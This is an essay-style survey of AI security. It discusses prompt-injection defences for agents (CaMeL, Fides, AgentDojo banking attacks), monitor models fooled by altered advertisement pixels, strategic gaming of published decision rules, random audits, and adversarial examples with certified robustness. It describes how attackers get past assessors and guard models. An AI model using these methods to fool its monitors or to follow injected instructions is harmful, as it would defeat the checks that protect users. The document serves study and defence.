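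An assessor protects less against attackers than against accidents, because it too is fallible. A forger can look for a cheque that the model misreads and the assessor rates as easy. Foerster and colleagues similarly attacked their computer-using agents by altering pixels in an advertisement. The model reading the screen chose the wrong place to click, and a second model meant to check that choice also missed the attack.

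### Narrow systems

Some proposals try to remove the cause of the problem instead of building limits around it. Schneier and Raghavan blame language models' gullibility partly on a poor grasp of context, and suggest making systems narrower. They think an AI agent can probably have only two of speed, intelligence and security. A general assistant that acts immediately on whatever it reads is fast and smart but not secure. One that waits for a person to review each unusual step could be smart and secure but would be slow.

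They recommend that a drive-through restaurant choose an agent that is fast and secure. The restaurant would train the agent narrowly on the language of ordering food, and the agent would pass anything else to a manager. If a customer asked for the contents of the cash drawer, the agent would not have to judge whether the request was reasonable.

However, training a model on a narrow subject may not be enough. When a customer asked a Taco Bell system for 18,000 cups of water, the request was phrased as an ordinary food order. A restaurant can prevent this with software that accepts only items on the menu, in quantities up to, say, 20. The same software protects the cash drawer, because no order can open it. A narrow system's security therefore comes more from how little it can do than from what it has learned. It can still make mistakes within its own job, as when a luggage scanner misses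 a pistol.

The trilemma is a rule of thumb, and engineers can change how much of one quality they give up to gain another. Foerster and colleagues compared two designs that use extra computation to make computer-using agents secure. Their version of CaMeL, which plans once at the start, processed 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent. The other design, based on a system called Fides, calls its planner again at every step while hiding untrusted text from it. It solved a similar number of tasks but processed 29.6 times as many tokens.

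### Predictors without goals

In 2025, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors proposed "Scientist AI", an intelligent system without agency that would explain the world instead of acting in it. One part would generate theories that account for the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. The system would have no goals of its own, and its designers would not train it to please anyone.

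Threats, bribes and guilt would have little effect on such a system, but false information could still mislead it. If someone fabricated the results of a hundred drug trials, a system that learned from them might overestimate the drug's chance of working. An explicit measure of uncertainty would help only if the system also accounted for the possibility of fraud.

A common objection is that users can build an agent out of a predictor. Someone who wants to make money could write a short program that repeatedly queries the predictor about which of several trades is most likely to make a profit, carries out the answer and reports the result back. The predictor would never have a goal, but the program and the predictor together would act as an agent that pursues profit. The combined system would also face the usual problems, since anyone who could plant false news in its reports could influence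 its trades.

The proposal still has some use despite this objection. A company that controls access to the predictor could refuse questions that look like part of such a loop, although users could disguise them. Engineers can also put fixed limits in the program around the predictor, since it is ordinary code. But the safety would then come from the access rules and the limits, which a user with an unrestricted copy of the predictor could leave out.

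Bengio and his co-authors also suggest using Scientist AI as a guard for other agents. It would estimate the probability that a proposed action causes harm, and the system would block the action if that probability was too high. The guard would resemble an assessor that forecasts harm instead of error. Even accurate estimates would leave some risk. If the threshold were one in 10,000, an agent that took a million actions just below it would cause harm about 100 times. The threshold would have to be stricter as agents did more, and the guard would then block more harmless actions.

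### Limits and generality

The main reply to the engineering view is that limits tight enough to guarantee safety may remove the generality that made the system worth having. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes a paper by 11 researchers from companies and universities who acknowledge that their designs "explicitly prevent" agents from "solving arbitrary tasks". They consider the added safety worth the loss of generality.

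It is a good tradeoff for the refund desk, where the company knows beforehand what the agent needs to do. It is worse for an assistant whose user says, "Deal with whatever is in my inbox." The right actions depend on what the emails ask for, so the user cannot list them in advance. The assistant can get its instructions only from the emails, even though they are untrusted data.

CaMeL's guarantee may not prevent an attack in this situation. In one of AgentDojo's banking tasks, the user asks the assistant to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. When Garby and colleagues ran this task with policies off, the planner wrote a program with a branch for every tool, so that the file's contents could determine which ones ran. The system still took only actions in the plan, but the plan now contained every action it could take, and an attack through the file succeeded. With policies on,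 CaMeL blocked all the attacks on the banking tasks but completed far fewer of the tasks.

As a compromise, Garby and colleagues built a system whose planner can approve certain uses of untrusted data before seeing any of it. With GPT-5.2, the system completed 36 of 48 ordinary banking runs, twice as many as CaMeL with policies on. Across three models, only two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both, the user had asked the assistant to pay a bill described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the bill. A rule about where data comes from cannot separate the real bill from the false one, because both arrive in the same file, so someone has to judge whether the bill looks right.

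The reply is weaker where tasks only seem to need this freedom. Foerster and colleagues argue that many computer tasks depend less on what appears on the screen than people assume, because steps such as closing a cookie notice recur everywhere and a planner can prepare for them. An assistant can also work under different limits for different jobs. For example, it could summarise any email but pay only companies that the user has paid before, so a first bill from a new plumber would go to the user for approval. Banks similarly send unusual payments to a manager. Because the manager can make exceptions, a fraudster can try to fool them.

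## Can a predictable system be safe from gaming?

A fraudster who cannot fool a bank's payment software can still get around its £500 limit, for example by asking four clerks for £499 each. This works whether or not the software has beliefs or goals, because the fraudster only needs to know the limit. If people can exploit any rule they can foresee, predictability and resistance to abuse conflict in every system, including a tax code or a human official.

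Goodhart's law, which the economist Charles Goodhart first stated about monetary policy in 1975, is a version of this claim. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) words it as "If a measure becomes the public's goal, it is no longer a good measure." Its example is a school that chooses pupils by the number of books in their parents' home, which correlates strongly with success at school. Once parents find out, they can fill an attic with cheap books that nobody reads, and the school can no longer learn much about a child from the number.

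The law doesn't specify how much worse the measure becomes. If the school asked each child to read a page aloud to a teacher, parents could know about the test for years and still find it hard to fake.

### A published pass mark

Hardt and colleagues modeled the problem as a game with two moves, which is now the basis of a field called strategic classification. A decision-maker publishes a rule. Each person then sees the rule and changes the features it uses if the result is worth the effort or expense. The decision-maker wants to judge people correctly as they were before they made any changes.

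Suppose a lender publishes a pass mark of 600, and people whose true score is at least 600 usually repay. A loan is worth £500 to an applicant. Applicants can raise their scores for £10 a point through tricks such as opening extra credit accounts, which don't make them more likely to repay. An applicant will therefore pay for up to 50 extra points, so everyone with a true score above 550 gets a loan, including those below 600 whom the lender meant to refuse.

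The lender can allow for this by moving the mark to 650. An applicant with 590 would then have to spend 6 to buy 60 points, which is more than the loan is worth. An applicant with 610 spends 4 to buy 40 points and gets the loan. The loans go to exactly the applicants whose original scores are above 600, even though the rule is public and people game it whenever it pays. A published rule can therefore stay accurate if the lender knows how much gaming costs.

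Honest applicants pay for this accuracy. The table assumes 100 applicants spread evenly between 550 and 600, and another 100 between 600 and 650.

| Pass mark | Unqualified applicants who get a loan | Qualified applicants who have to pay | Total cost to qualified applicants | Total cost to unqualified applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 250 |
| 625 | 50 | 50 | 62.5 | 187.5 |
| 650 | 0 | 100 | 250 | 0 |

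Applicants spend 250 in every row, so a higher mark only shifts that spending from unqualified applicants to qualified ones. The first 50 mistakes are also much cheaper to prevent than the last 50. A lender that cared about its applicants might set the mark no higher than 625.

*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller et al., 2018) proves a general version of this trade-off. It defines "social burden" as the average cost that qualified people would have to incur to be sure of acceptance. For a broad class of cost functions, an institution that makes its decisions more accurate by anticipating gaming always increases this burden.

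They also show that the burden can fall more heavily on disadvantaged groups. Suppose raising a score costs richer applicants 0.05 a point and poorer applicants 0.2. If the pass mark is 650, a rich applicant with a score of 560 pays 4.5 for the missing 90 points and gets a loan. A poor applicant with 620 needs only 30 points, but they would cost 6, so the applicant gives up. No single pass mark gives the right decisions for both groups.

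A lender also has to estimate these costs and may get them wrong. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. A spammer can freely reword a message, but removing its malware link defeats its purpose. The method beat a standard classifier even when the cost estimates were substantially wrong and there was only a little gaming. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) reports a large field experiment in Kenya in which rules that accounted for the cost of manipulating each behaviour also outperformed standard ones.

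### Hiding the rule

If nobody knew the pass mark or tried to guess it, the lender could leave it at 600 and make the right decisions without burdening anyone. But Hardt and colleagues call secrecy "not a robust solution" because rules leak, and outsiders can often work them out from decisions. If scores run from 300 to 850 and someone can submit test applications, ten answers are enough to find the exact mark, because each answer can halve the remaining range.

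Most people don't have that many answers, so they guess. Suppose an applicant with a score of 620 has heard that the mark is about 640. She spends 2 to raise her score by 20 points, but the lender refuses her because its secret mark is 650. She has wasted her money, and the lender has lost a good customer. The lender raised its mark assuming that qualified people would respond correctly, then withheld the information they needed to do so.

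Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, use the term "price of opacity" for the increase in a decision-maker's error when it keeps its rule secret. They measured it on records from Prosper, a lending platform, with simulated applicants who tried to learn the rule from other people's results. When each applicant had seen only a few results, secrecy raised the error rate by about 9 percentage points. With 4,096 results each, the increase was still about 4 points. One simulated applicant would have got a loan with her original details, but the lender refused her because she changed them after seeing that nearly all her contacts had been refused.

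Secrecy can also help, as Ghalme and colleagues show, but it is risky when the rule keeps changing. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) studies people who know only past rules, like students who see last year's admission cutoffs, and who respond to a weighted average of them. In the worst case, hiding the current rule can multiply the decision-maker's mistakes by about 1/(1 − *γ*), where *γ* measures how slowly people forget old rules. If *γ* is 0.9, mistakes increase roughly tenfold.

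A decision-maker can also reveal only part of its decision rule. Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues (2024) found in *Bayesian Strategic Classification* that this can work better than full disclosure, because the same partial information may be enough for qualified people to pass but not for unqualified ones.

A job interview can be predictable and still discourage cramming if the firm says that it will test one of two subjects but not which one. Suppose the job is worth 5 to a candidate who knows neither subject, and cramming either one takes effort equivalent to 3. If the firm announces the subject, the candidate crams it and comes out 2 ahead. If the firm doesn't, cramming both takes effort equivalent to 6, which is more than the job is worth. Cramming only one brings an average of 0.5 × 5 − 3 = −0.5 if the two are equally likely. A candidate who already knows both subjects doesn't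 need to prepare.

In *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026) built a learning method around this idea. The decision-maker publishes a set of possible rules and privately chooses one. On artificial data chosen to demonstrate the effect, accuracy was 88.4% when people knew the exact rule, 94.5% with two possible rules and 99.2% with three. An intermediate amount of ambiguity usually gave the best results. The method assumes that people change their features only if this guarantees success under every possible rule, so people willing to take a chance might do more damage than these figures imply.

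### Random audits

In the interview, the firm picks the subject. An inspector can choose at random, so nobody can guess the choice by studying the inspector's habits.

Suppose a haulage firm gains 4 by overloading its lorries on a day without an inspection, and loses 12 if an inspector catches it. The inspector has time for one visit every four days. If the firm knows the timetable of visits, it overloads on the three days without a visit and gains 12 every four days.

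Now suppose the inspector draws a card each morning and visits if it is a heart. If the probability of a visit is *p*, the firm's average gain from overloading on any day is

4(1 − *p*) − 12*p* = 4 − 16*p*.

This is zero when *p* is 25%. The inspector makes no more visits than before, on average, but the firm no longer profits from cheating. If *p* were 30%, the firm would lose an average of 0.8 on each day it overloaded.

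Game theorists call a plan like the inspector's a mixed strategy. The inspector can announce it, and probably should, since a firm that thought visits were rarer would overload its lorries. Everyone can then forecast about 25 visits in the next 100 days, and almost certainly between 12 and 38, but nobody can forecast whether one will come tomorrow. Similarly, Danzig (2022) points out in *Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences* that people accept that they cannot predict stock prices, even though stock markets have disclosure requirements and standard accounting principles.

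The inspector has to stick to the policy even after it has worked. Once every firm obeys, the inspector finds no violations and may be tempted to stop visiting. Firms that suspect this will start to cheat again. The inspector can reassure honest firms, and warn the others, by publishing a record of visits afterwards.

The lender could also spare honest applicants by keeping the mark at 600 and thoroughly auditing a random share of applications. An applicant with 599 needs only one extra point, which costs 0.1, so a small risk of refusal will not put them off. If refusal were the only consequence, the lender would have to audit 98% of applications to deter gaming. With an added fine of 15, auditing a quarter would be enough. The lender would pay for the audits, and qualified applicants would pay nothing. But opening credit accounts is legal, so a lender can hardly fine people for it. Much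 gaming breaks no rule, so the threat behind an audit is often weak.

The threat is also weak against an attacker who loses nothing by getting caught. Without the penalty of 12, the haulage firm would gain 4(1 − *p*), which is positive unless the inspector comes every day. Someone who sends prompt injections from throwaway email accounts is in much the same position and can keep trying. So the randomness in how a language model picks its words is poor protection against attack. *FlyAI*'s general claim that a less predictable system is safer holds only where the attacker loses something by failing.

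### Public methods and secret keys

A random audit depends on keeping one fact secret for a few hours. Cryptographers also try to keep the secret part of a system as small as possible. In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knew its full method. Only the key should have to be secret, and users should be able to change it easily.

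Modern ciphers follow Kerckhoffs's principle that a cipher should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. Anyone can read how the Advanced Encryption Standard works, but a 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> possible values, and a computer that tried a trillion a second would need around ten billion billion years to try them all. Knowing the method therefore hardly helps an attacker who doesn't have the key, even though the cipher's behaviour is completely predictable to anyone who does.

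A lender's pass mark would be a poor secret key, because ten of the lender's answers can reveal it. A learned model's parameters take longer to work out, but every decision reveals something about them, and the owner can't replace them as easily as a password. A learned system that is safe only while its parameters stay secret therefore fails Kerckhoffs's test. If the whole model is public, it can resist gaming only if its inputs are hard to fake.

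Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, say more exactly what this requires. They argue that disclosing something about a decision system can seriously increase harmful gaming only if four conditions all hold:

1. The system uses an imperfect stand-in for what the decision-maker really wants to know.
2. The disclosure concerns features that people can change to improve their result.
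3. Changing those features is worth the cost.
4. The change makes people look more eligible without making them more eligible or correcting a mistake about them.

The number of books in a home meets all four conditions. Age fails the second because people can't change it. A record of repaying debts on time largely fails the fourth because the obvious way to improve it is to repay on time. A lender could safely publish a model whose inputs were all like age or repayment history, but a single easily faked input might let unqualified people through.

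Cofone and Strandburg add that a complicated model can be hard to game even if it is public, since applicants will not know which combination of changes would help them. That may be true of someone filling in a form by hand, but someone with a copy of the model can have a computer search for the easiest change that would work. The problem is worse for image classifiers, because altering a few pixels in a photo of a pistol takes almost no effort and does not change the pistol itself.

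Fixed limits outside the model, such as a daily cap on refunds, can also be public, because a thief who knows the cap still can't exceed it.

A decision-maker that sees the same people repeatedly can make honesty the better long-term choice. *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026) models a series of levels that people can move up and down. It describes designs under which a self-interested person will reach any level by honest effort alone, even though gaming remains easier at each step.

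Cofone and Strandburg also warn that organisations may exaggerate the danger of gaming to hide bias or poor decisions. New York City officials, for example, have cited gaming as a reason not to explain to parents how the school admissions lottery works. Cofone and Strandburg would start by publishing facts that nobody can game, such as a system's error rates for different groups, and would show some of the riskier details only to auditors. This makes a system more predictable to auditors than to the people it is used to judge, so it only partly meets Bostrom and Yudkowsky's demand.

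### Rules and standards

Legal scholars have long debated a similar choice between rules and standards. A speed limit of 30 miles per hour is a rule, which tells drivers in advance what the law forbids. "Drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard, which leaves a court to decide afterwards whether a driver broke it. Louis Kaplow's *Rules versus Standards* (1992) argues that rules take more work to write, while standards take more work to apply, both for courts and for people who want to know what they may do. Rules therefore tend to be better for things that people do often, such as driving, because lawmakers do the work once and millions of people benefit.

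Precise rules also create loopholes. Banks in the United States have to report cash transactions above $10,000, so someone with money to hide can deposit $9,000 on Monday and $9,000 on Tuesday. In 1986 Congress made it a crime to split transactions to avoid the report. This law depends on a person's purpose, so choosing a different amount doesn't get around it. But it also creates uncertainty for a restaurant owner who honestly deposits $9,000 in takings every week, because investigators might misread the pattern.

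Somebody has to apply a standard to each case, and people can lie to that person. A depositor can invent an innocent reason for splitting the money, just as a thief can invent a reason for the guard to open the archive. Replacing a rule with a standard may therefore reduce gaming but increase manipulation. A language model could apply a standard such as "refund customers who deserve it" in seconds, which would lower one of the costs that Kaplow identified, but customers could argue with the model and some would lie to it.

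Courts make standards more foreseeable by following precedent, although each published judgment may also show people how close they can get to the line.

A frozen learned classifier can combine the weaknesses of rules and standards. It gives the same answer to the same input, so an attacker who finds a gap can use it repeatedly, like a loophole in a rule. But honest people can't read what it has learned, so they may find its decisions as hard to predict as a court's rulings under a vague standard. An attacker can get around this by running thousands of test queries, which an ordinary borrower will never do.

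### What an attacker can do with a forecast

Whether a forecast helps an attacker depends on what the forecast is about. It helps a haulage firm to know when its next check will come, and it helps a candidate who wants to cram to know the interview subject. In these cases, making a single act predictable makes the system easier to game. But a single act can be predictable and still hard to exploit. Everyone knows that a driving examiner will fail a candidate who cannot steer, but this is hard to exploit because the easiest way to avoid failing is to learn to steer.

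Forecasts of failure are harder to publish safely, because they are useful to both safety engineers and attackers. Suppose an airport learns that its scanner often misses pistols in bags full of laptops. Publishing this would help smugglers unless the airport also searched every such bag by hand. A system's validity envelope, the range of cases in which it is known to work, is therefore safe to publish only if the system refuses cases outside it or passes them to something that can handle them. Even then, smugglers may look for failures inside the envelope that the airport has not yet found.

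Consistency has a more mixed effect. An attacker can reuse a trick that works on a consistent system, or keep trying an inconsistent one until something works. Either way, the owner has to find the trick and block it. Cofone and Strandburg cite research on Uber drivers who worked together through online forums to game the company's software. Uber identified some of the loopholes and kept updating the system. Danzig similarly suggests that people should reassess machines continually, as they do junior officials, rather than test them once and then trust them. But each update can make a system less predictable to honest people who had learned how it worked.

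Publishing a general policy does much less harm. A borrower needs to know which facts a lender will consider and what the passing score is, but not which applications the lender will check this week. The lender can publish both the list of facts and the passing score if the facts are hard to fake, or if it has set the score to allow for gaming and accepts that this will hurt honest applicants.

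## Can a system be exploited without having agency?

Applicants usually have to spend money to raise their credit scores, but a person can alter thousands of pixels in a digital image for almost nothing. Image classifiers are therefore easy targets. They also have no agency or self-awareness, even in the functional sense, because they only run a fixed series of calculations on an image and return a label. If people can still exploit them reliably, a system does not need agency to be vulnerable.

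### Ten thousand small changes

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they behave too much like a simple weighted sum. Many researchers had at first suspected almost the opposite, that the networks were too complicated and responded erratically between their training images.

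Take a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, and let the brightness *x* of each pixel run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The simplest possible scanner multiplies each pixel by a weight *w* and adds up the results:

score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₁₀,₀₀₀*x*₁₀,₀₀₀.

A positive score means "pistol" and a negative one means "no pistol". Suppose every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and an attacker may change each pixel by at most 0.02. A change of 0.02 is about five of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image, which is hard to notice.

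To lower the score, the attacker darkens every pixel with a positive weight and brightens every pixel with a negative one. Each change lowers the score by only 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002, but all 10,000 changes work in the same direction, so together they lower it by 2. A bag that scored 1.5 now scores −0.5, and the scanner passes it. In general, if *n* is the number of inputs, *m* the average size of a weight and *ε* the largest permitted change, the attacker can move the score by

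*ε* × *m* × *n*.

Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. Their average effect is zero, and their typical effect grows only with the square root of *n*, which here is 0.0002 × √10,000 = 0.02. The deliberate attack is a hundred times stronger than random noise that looks just as faint. A scanner could work well on thousands of grainy images and still fail on one that somebody altered on purpose.

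The calculation assumes that the weights do not shrink as the number of inputs grows. It also describes a weighted sum, which is simpler than a deep network, but Goodfellow and colleagues supposed that a network behaves roughly like a weighted sum for small changes around any one image. They tested this with an attack that works out whether brightening each pixel would increase the network's error, then changes every pixel by the same small amount in the direction that increases it. A change no larger than the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record made GoogLeNet, a photo classifier, give the wrong label. Larger changes to handwritten digits, which left them readable, raised one network's error rate to 89.4%.

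Goodfellow and colleagues then added attacked images to that network's training, a method called adversarial training, and the error rate under attack fell to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size left the error rate between 86% and 91%, as expected if random changes cancel out.

The attack's success does not prove that the explanation is right. Many networks are built from straight pieces, like a curve made of short straight lines, and the explanation requires an image and its altered copy to lie on the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that they lie on different pieces, and that the network bent more often in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. The paper concludes that this falsifies the explanation's basic assumption. However, a network's output can still change steadily in one direction across many bends, so the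 sum may remain a useful approximation.

### Patterns that people cannot see

The linear explanation leaves open why training produces weights that an attacker can exploit. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that training produces these weights because they detect patterns that really do predict the correct label.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any number calculated from an image, such as how furry it looks. With two classes, labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature *f* is useful if the average of *y* × *f* is above zero, which means it tends to indicate the right class. It is robust if this average stays above zero even after an attacker makes the worst permitted change to every image. A useful feature is non-robust if an attacker can reverse it. Ordinary training optimizes only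 for accuracy, so a classifier will learn both robust and non-robust features.

Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes. They altered each photo slightly so that an ordinary classifier mistook it for another class, then relabelled it as that class. A person might see an obvious dog labelled "cat". They trained a new classifier on only these photos and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled ones.

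With randomly chosen false labels, the new classifier got 63.3% of the normal photos right, compared with 95.3% after ordinary training and 10% for guessing. Traces of the visible shapes might explain a little of this, so another version of the experiment used a fixed false label for each class, such as labelling all dogs as cats. A classifier that had learned from visible shapes would then call a normal dog a cat and be wrong nearly every time. The new classifier still got 43.7% right, so it must have learned something true about dogs and cats from alterations that people can hardly see.

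This result also helps explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another. Two networks trained on similar photos are likely to learn similar fragile patterns. A smuggler could therefore develop an attack on a classifier built at home and try it on an airport scanner without knowing the scanner's parameters, which makes keeping those parameters secret even less useful.

The experiment shows that the patterns predict labels for other photos from the same collection, but they might not do so for photos from a different camera. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the patterns are as useful as ordinary features, arguing that if they were, a network should be able to learn good representations of images from them alone.

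Ilyas and colleagues also accept that fragile patterns may not be the only cause. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the term "adversarial bugs" for attacks that exploit blind spots in one particular network's parameters rather than these patterns. Engineers might remove a bug by retraining the network, but a new network trained on the same images would probably learn the same fragile patterns.

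### Accuracy against robustness

If fragile patterns help a classifier get the right answer, a classifier that ignores them should make more mistakes on ordinary images. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved this for an artificial problem.

Each case in the problem has one strong clue, which is right 95% of the time, and many weak clues. Suppose there are 10,000 weak clues, and each is a random number with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of +0.03 for one class or −0.03 for the other. A single weak clue is right only about 51% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of just 0.01, so it points to the right class about 99.9% of the time, and an accurate classifier will rely on it.

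An attacker who shifts every clue by 0.06 moves the average from +0.03 to −0.03, and the average then points to the wrong class about 99.9% of the time. The strong clue is either +1 or −1, so the same shift hardly affects it. A classifier that used only the strong clue would be right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

In this example, a classifier can't be both 99% accurate on ordinary cases and accurate under attack. The strong clue is wrong in 5% of ordinary cases, and the classifier is wrong in only 1%, so when the strong clue conflicts with the weak ones, the classifier can follow the strong clue at most a fifth of the time. Under attack, the weak clues point the wrong way and the strong clue is right in 95% of cases. These cases look just like the ordinary conflicts, so the classifier still follows the strong clue at most a fifth of the time. Its accuracy under attack is therefore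 at most 0.95 × 0.2 = 19%.

More generally, if the strong clue is right with probability *p* and the classifier's ordinary error rate is *δ*, its accuracy under attack is at most *δ* × *p*/(1 − *p*). With *p* = 0.95 this gives:

| Accuracy on ordinary cases | Highest possible accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| 95% | 95% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 98% | 38% |
| 99% | 19% |
| 100% | 0% |

The proof holds for this problem because no clue is both perfect and robust. Real images may contain such a clue. A person can usually recognise a pistol despite faint changes to the pixels, perhaps from its outline, and a classifier that learned to do the same might not have to sacrifice accuracy for robustness. Ilyas and colleagues describe a very similar problem in which adversarial training finds a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier that ordinary training misses.

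The trade-off also depends on the amount of training data. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training made classifiers more accurate on ordinary images when they trained on few examples, especially with handwritten digits, but less accurate when they trained on the full datasets.

### How large a robust model must be

Another possible cost of robustness is size. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, measure robustness by the most that a model's output can change when its input moves by one unit of distance. Mathematicians call this number the Lipschitz constant, *L*. If *L* is small, a faint change to an image cannot change the output much. For *n* training examples with *d* numbers each, and a model with *k* parameters, they proved that a close fit to the data requires *L* to be at least of the order of

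√(*nd*/*k*).

Suppose there are a million training images of 10,000 pixels each. Ignoring constant factors, a model with a million parameters, one per image, has an *L* of at least 100. With 100 million parameters the minimum is 10, and with 10 billion it is 1. Fitting the images smoothly therefore takes about *d* times (here, 10,000 times) as many parameters as just fitting them.

The proof starts from a single smooth function chosen before anyone has seen the data. Some of the labels are partly random, and the chance that this function matches them is at most about e<sup>−*nd*/*L*²</sup>. A good chance of finding a function that fits therefore requires at least about e<sup>*nd*/*L*²</sup> candidates. The number of different functions that a model can represent grows exponentially with its number of parameters, *k*, so *k* has to be at least about *nd*/*L*², which rearranges to the formula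 above.

This argument needs several assumptions. The labels must contain noise, and the model must fit them more closely than the noise justifies, so the result may not apply if a developer stops training early. The parameters cannot be astronomically large. Bubeck and Sellke measure error by squared differences, as in predicting a quantity, rather than by counting wrong labels. They also assume isoperimetry, which means roughly that any smooth function takes almost the same value on nearly all of the data. Points spread evenly over a sphere in many dimensions have this property, but nobody knows how well photographs satisfy it. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) shows that without this assumption the minimum loses its factor of *d* and drops to the order of √(*n*/*k*). *The Price of Robustness* (2026) extends the approach to classifiers.

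Bubeck and Sellke also estimated that a robust classifier for ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million photos, would need 10 to 100 billion parameters, though they called the estimate "highly speculative". The classifiers that researchers had trained for robustness by then had 0.1 to 1 billion. If the estimate is right, those classifiers were too small to be robust, however well they were trained. But the theorem gives only a minimum number of parameters. A model with enough parameters can still be fragile, because ordinary training does not optimize for a smooth fit.

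### A guarantee from random noise

Even if an adversarially trained classifier resists one attack, a better attack might succeed, and adding parameters would not fix this weakness. Attackers have broken many published defences this way. Some researchers therefore look for defences that they can prove work. One such defence, randomised smoothing, works with any classifier, however large, because it does not require knowing how the classifier reaches its answers. Lecuyer and colleagues proposed it, but their proof understated the protection it gives. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) then proved the strongest guarantee possible without knowing how the classifier works.

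The method makes many copies of an image and adds fresh random noise to each, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation *σ*. The classifier labels every copy, and the most common label becomes the final answer. If the most common label comes up with probability *p*<sub>A</sub>, and the runner-up with probability *p*<sub>B</sub>, no change to the image smaller than

*R* = (*σ*/2) × [Φ⁻¹(*p*<sub>A</sub>) − Φ⁻¹(*p*<sub>B</sub>)]

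can alter the final answer. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. For example, 99% of a bell curve lies below 2.33 standard deviations above its average, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33. If the noise is 0.5, the top label has a probability of 99% and the runner-up has 1%, then *R* = 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33), or about 1.16.

With only two labels, it is fairly easy to see why this works. Suppose the noisy copies of a bag's image get the label "pistol" 99% of the time, and an attacker wants to shift the image enough to bring that share below half. Among all classifiers that fit the 99% figure, the easiest to attack has a straight boundary between its two labels, perpendicular to the direction of the shift. Since 99% of the copies fall on the near side, the boundary must be 2.33 standard deviations from the original image. The noise has a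 standard deviation of 0.5, so the attacker must shift the image by at least 2.33 × 0.5, or 1.16, whichever of these classifiers is used.

The formula measures the size of a change by squaring the change to each pixel, adding up the squares and taking the square root. Turning one pixel from black to white is a change of size 1, and so is changing each of 10,000 pixels by 0.01. The guarantee covers both. The attack on the simple scanner changed each of the 10,000 pixels by 0.02, which is a change of size 2, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. With the same noise, the guarantee would cover that attack only if the top label had a probability of about 99.997% or more.

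More noise can extend the guarantee, but it also hides what is in the picture. Cohen and colleagues reported these results for ImageNet:

| Size of change | Noise (*σ*) | Correct on ordinary photos | Correct with a guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

The guarantee can also be wrong, because nobody can calculate the two probabilities exactly for a neural network and the method has to estimate them from samples. Taking more samples can make the chance of error as small as the user likes. The proof shows only that the answer stays the same, so if the scanner misses a pistol in the original image, it will also miss the pistol in every nearby image.

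The largest gap is that the formula's guarantee does not cover changes that alter many pixels by a large amount, which can happen when a photo is rotated slightly or partly covered with a bright sticker. A smuggler who wraps the pistol in foil or packs it at an odd angle produces a new image far outside the radius. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) notes that researchers have tried to extend the method to other kinds of change, and that others have proved negative results about it.

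Within the radius, however, the protection does not depend on secrecy. An attacker who knows the classifier, the amount of noise and the method still cannot change the answer. This satisfies Kerckhoffs's principle without needing a key.

### Classifiers in 2025 and 2026

Researchers compare defended classifiers on RobustBench, a public ranking. *VanillaBench* (2026) describes RobustBench's test, AutoAttack, as a combination of four attack methods that the field widely accepts as strong. A score shows how many images a classifier still labels correctly under those four attacks. It does not prove robustness, so a better attack could lower it.

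*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) gives AutoAttack results for defended ImageNet classifiers on a sample of 1,000 photos, with each colour value changed by at most 4 steps out of 255. In the eleven lowest-ranked of 17 additional models, accuracy was between 69.6% and 79.1% on ordinary photos and between 38.8% and 53.6% under attack. The other six did better against a related attack, so these figures do not show the best that defences can achieve. Four of the eleven are useful for comparison:

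| Model and year | Parameters | Ordinary photos | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B, 2022 | 87.8 million | 75.3% | 38.8% |
| Swin-B, 2024 | 87.8 million | 79.1% | 53.1% |
| ViT-S, 2023 | 22.8 million | 73.4% | 49.5% |
| XCiT-L12, 2022 | 103.8 million | 75.8% | 49.6% |

The two Swin-B models have the same number of parameters, but the later one is both more accurate and more robust. Even if accuracy and robustness eventually conflict, the earlier model had not reached the point where gaining one meant losing the other. The smallest model in the table is about as robust as the largest, which has more than four times as many parameters, so size alone does not explain robustness in this range. All four models have far fewer than the 10 billion parameters in Bubeck and Sellke's estimate, so they cannot test it.

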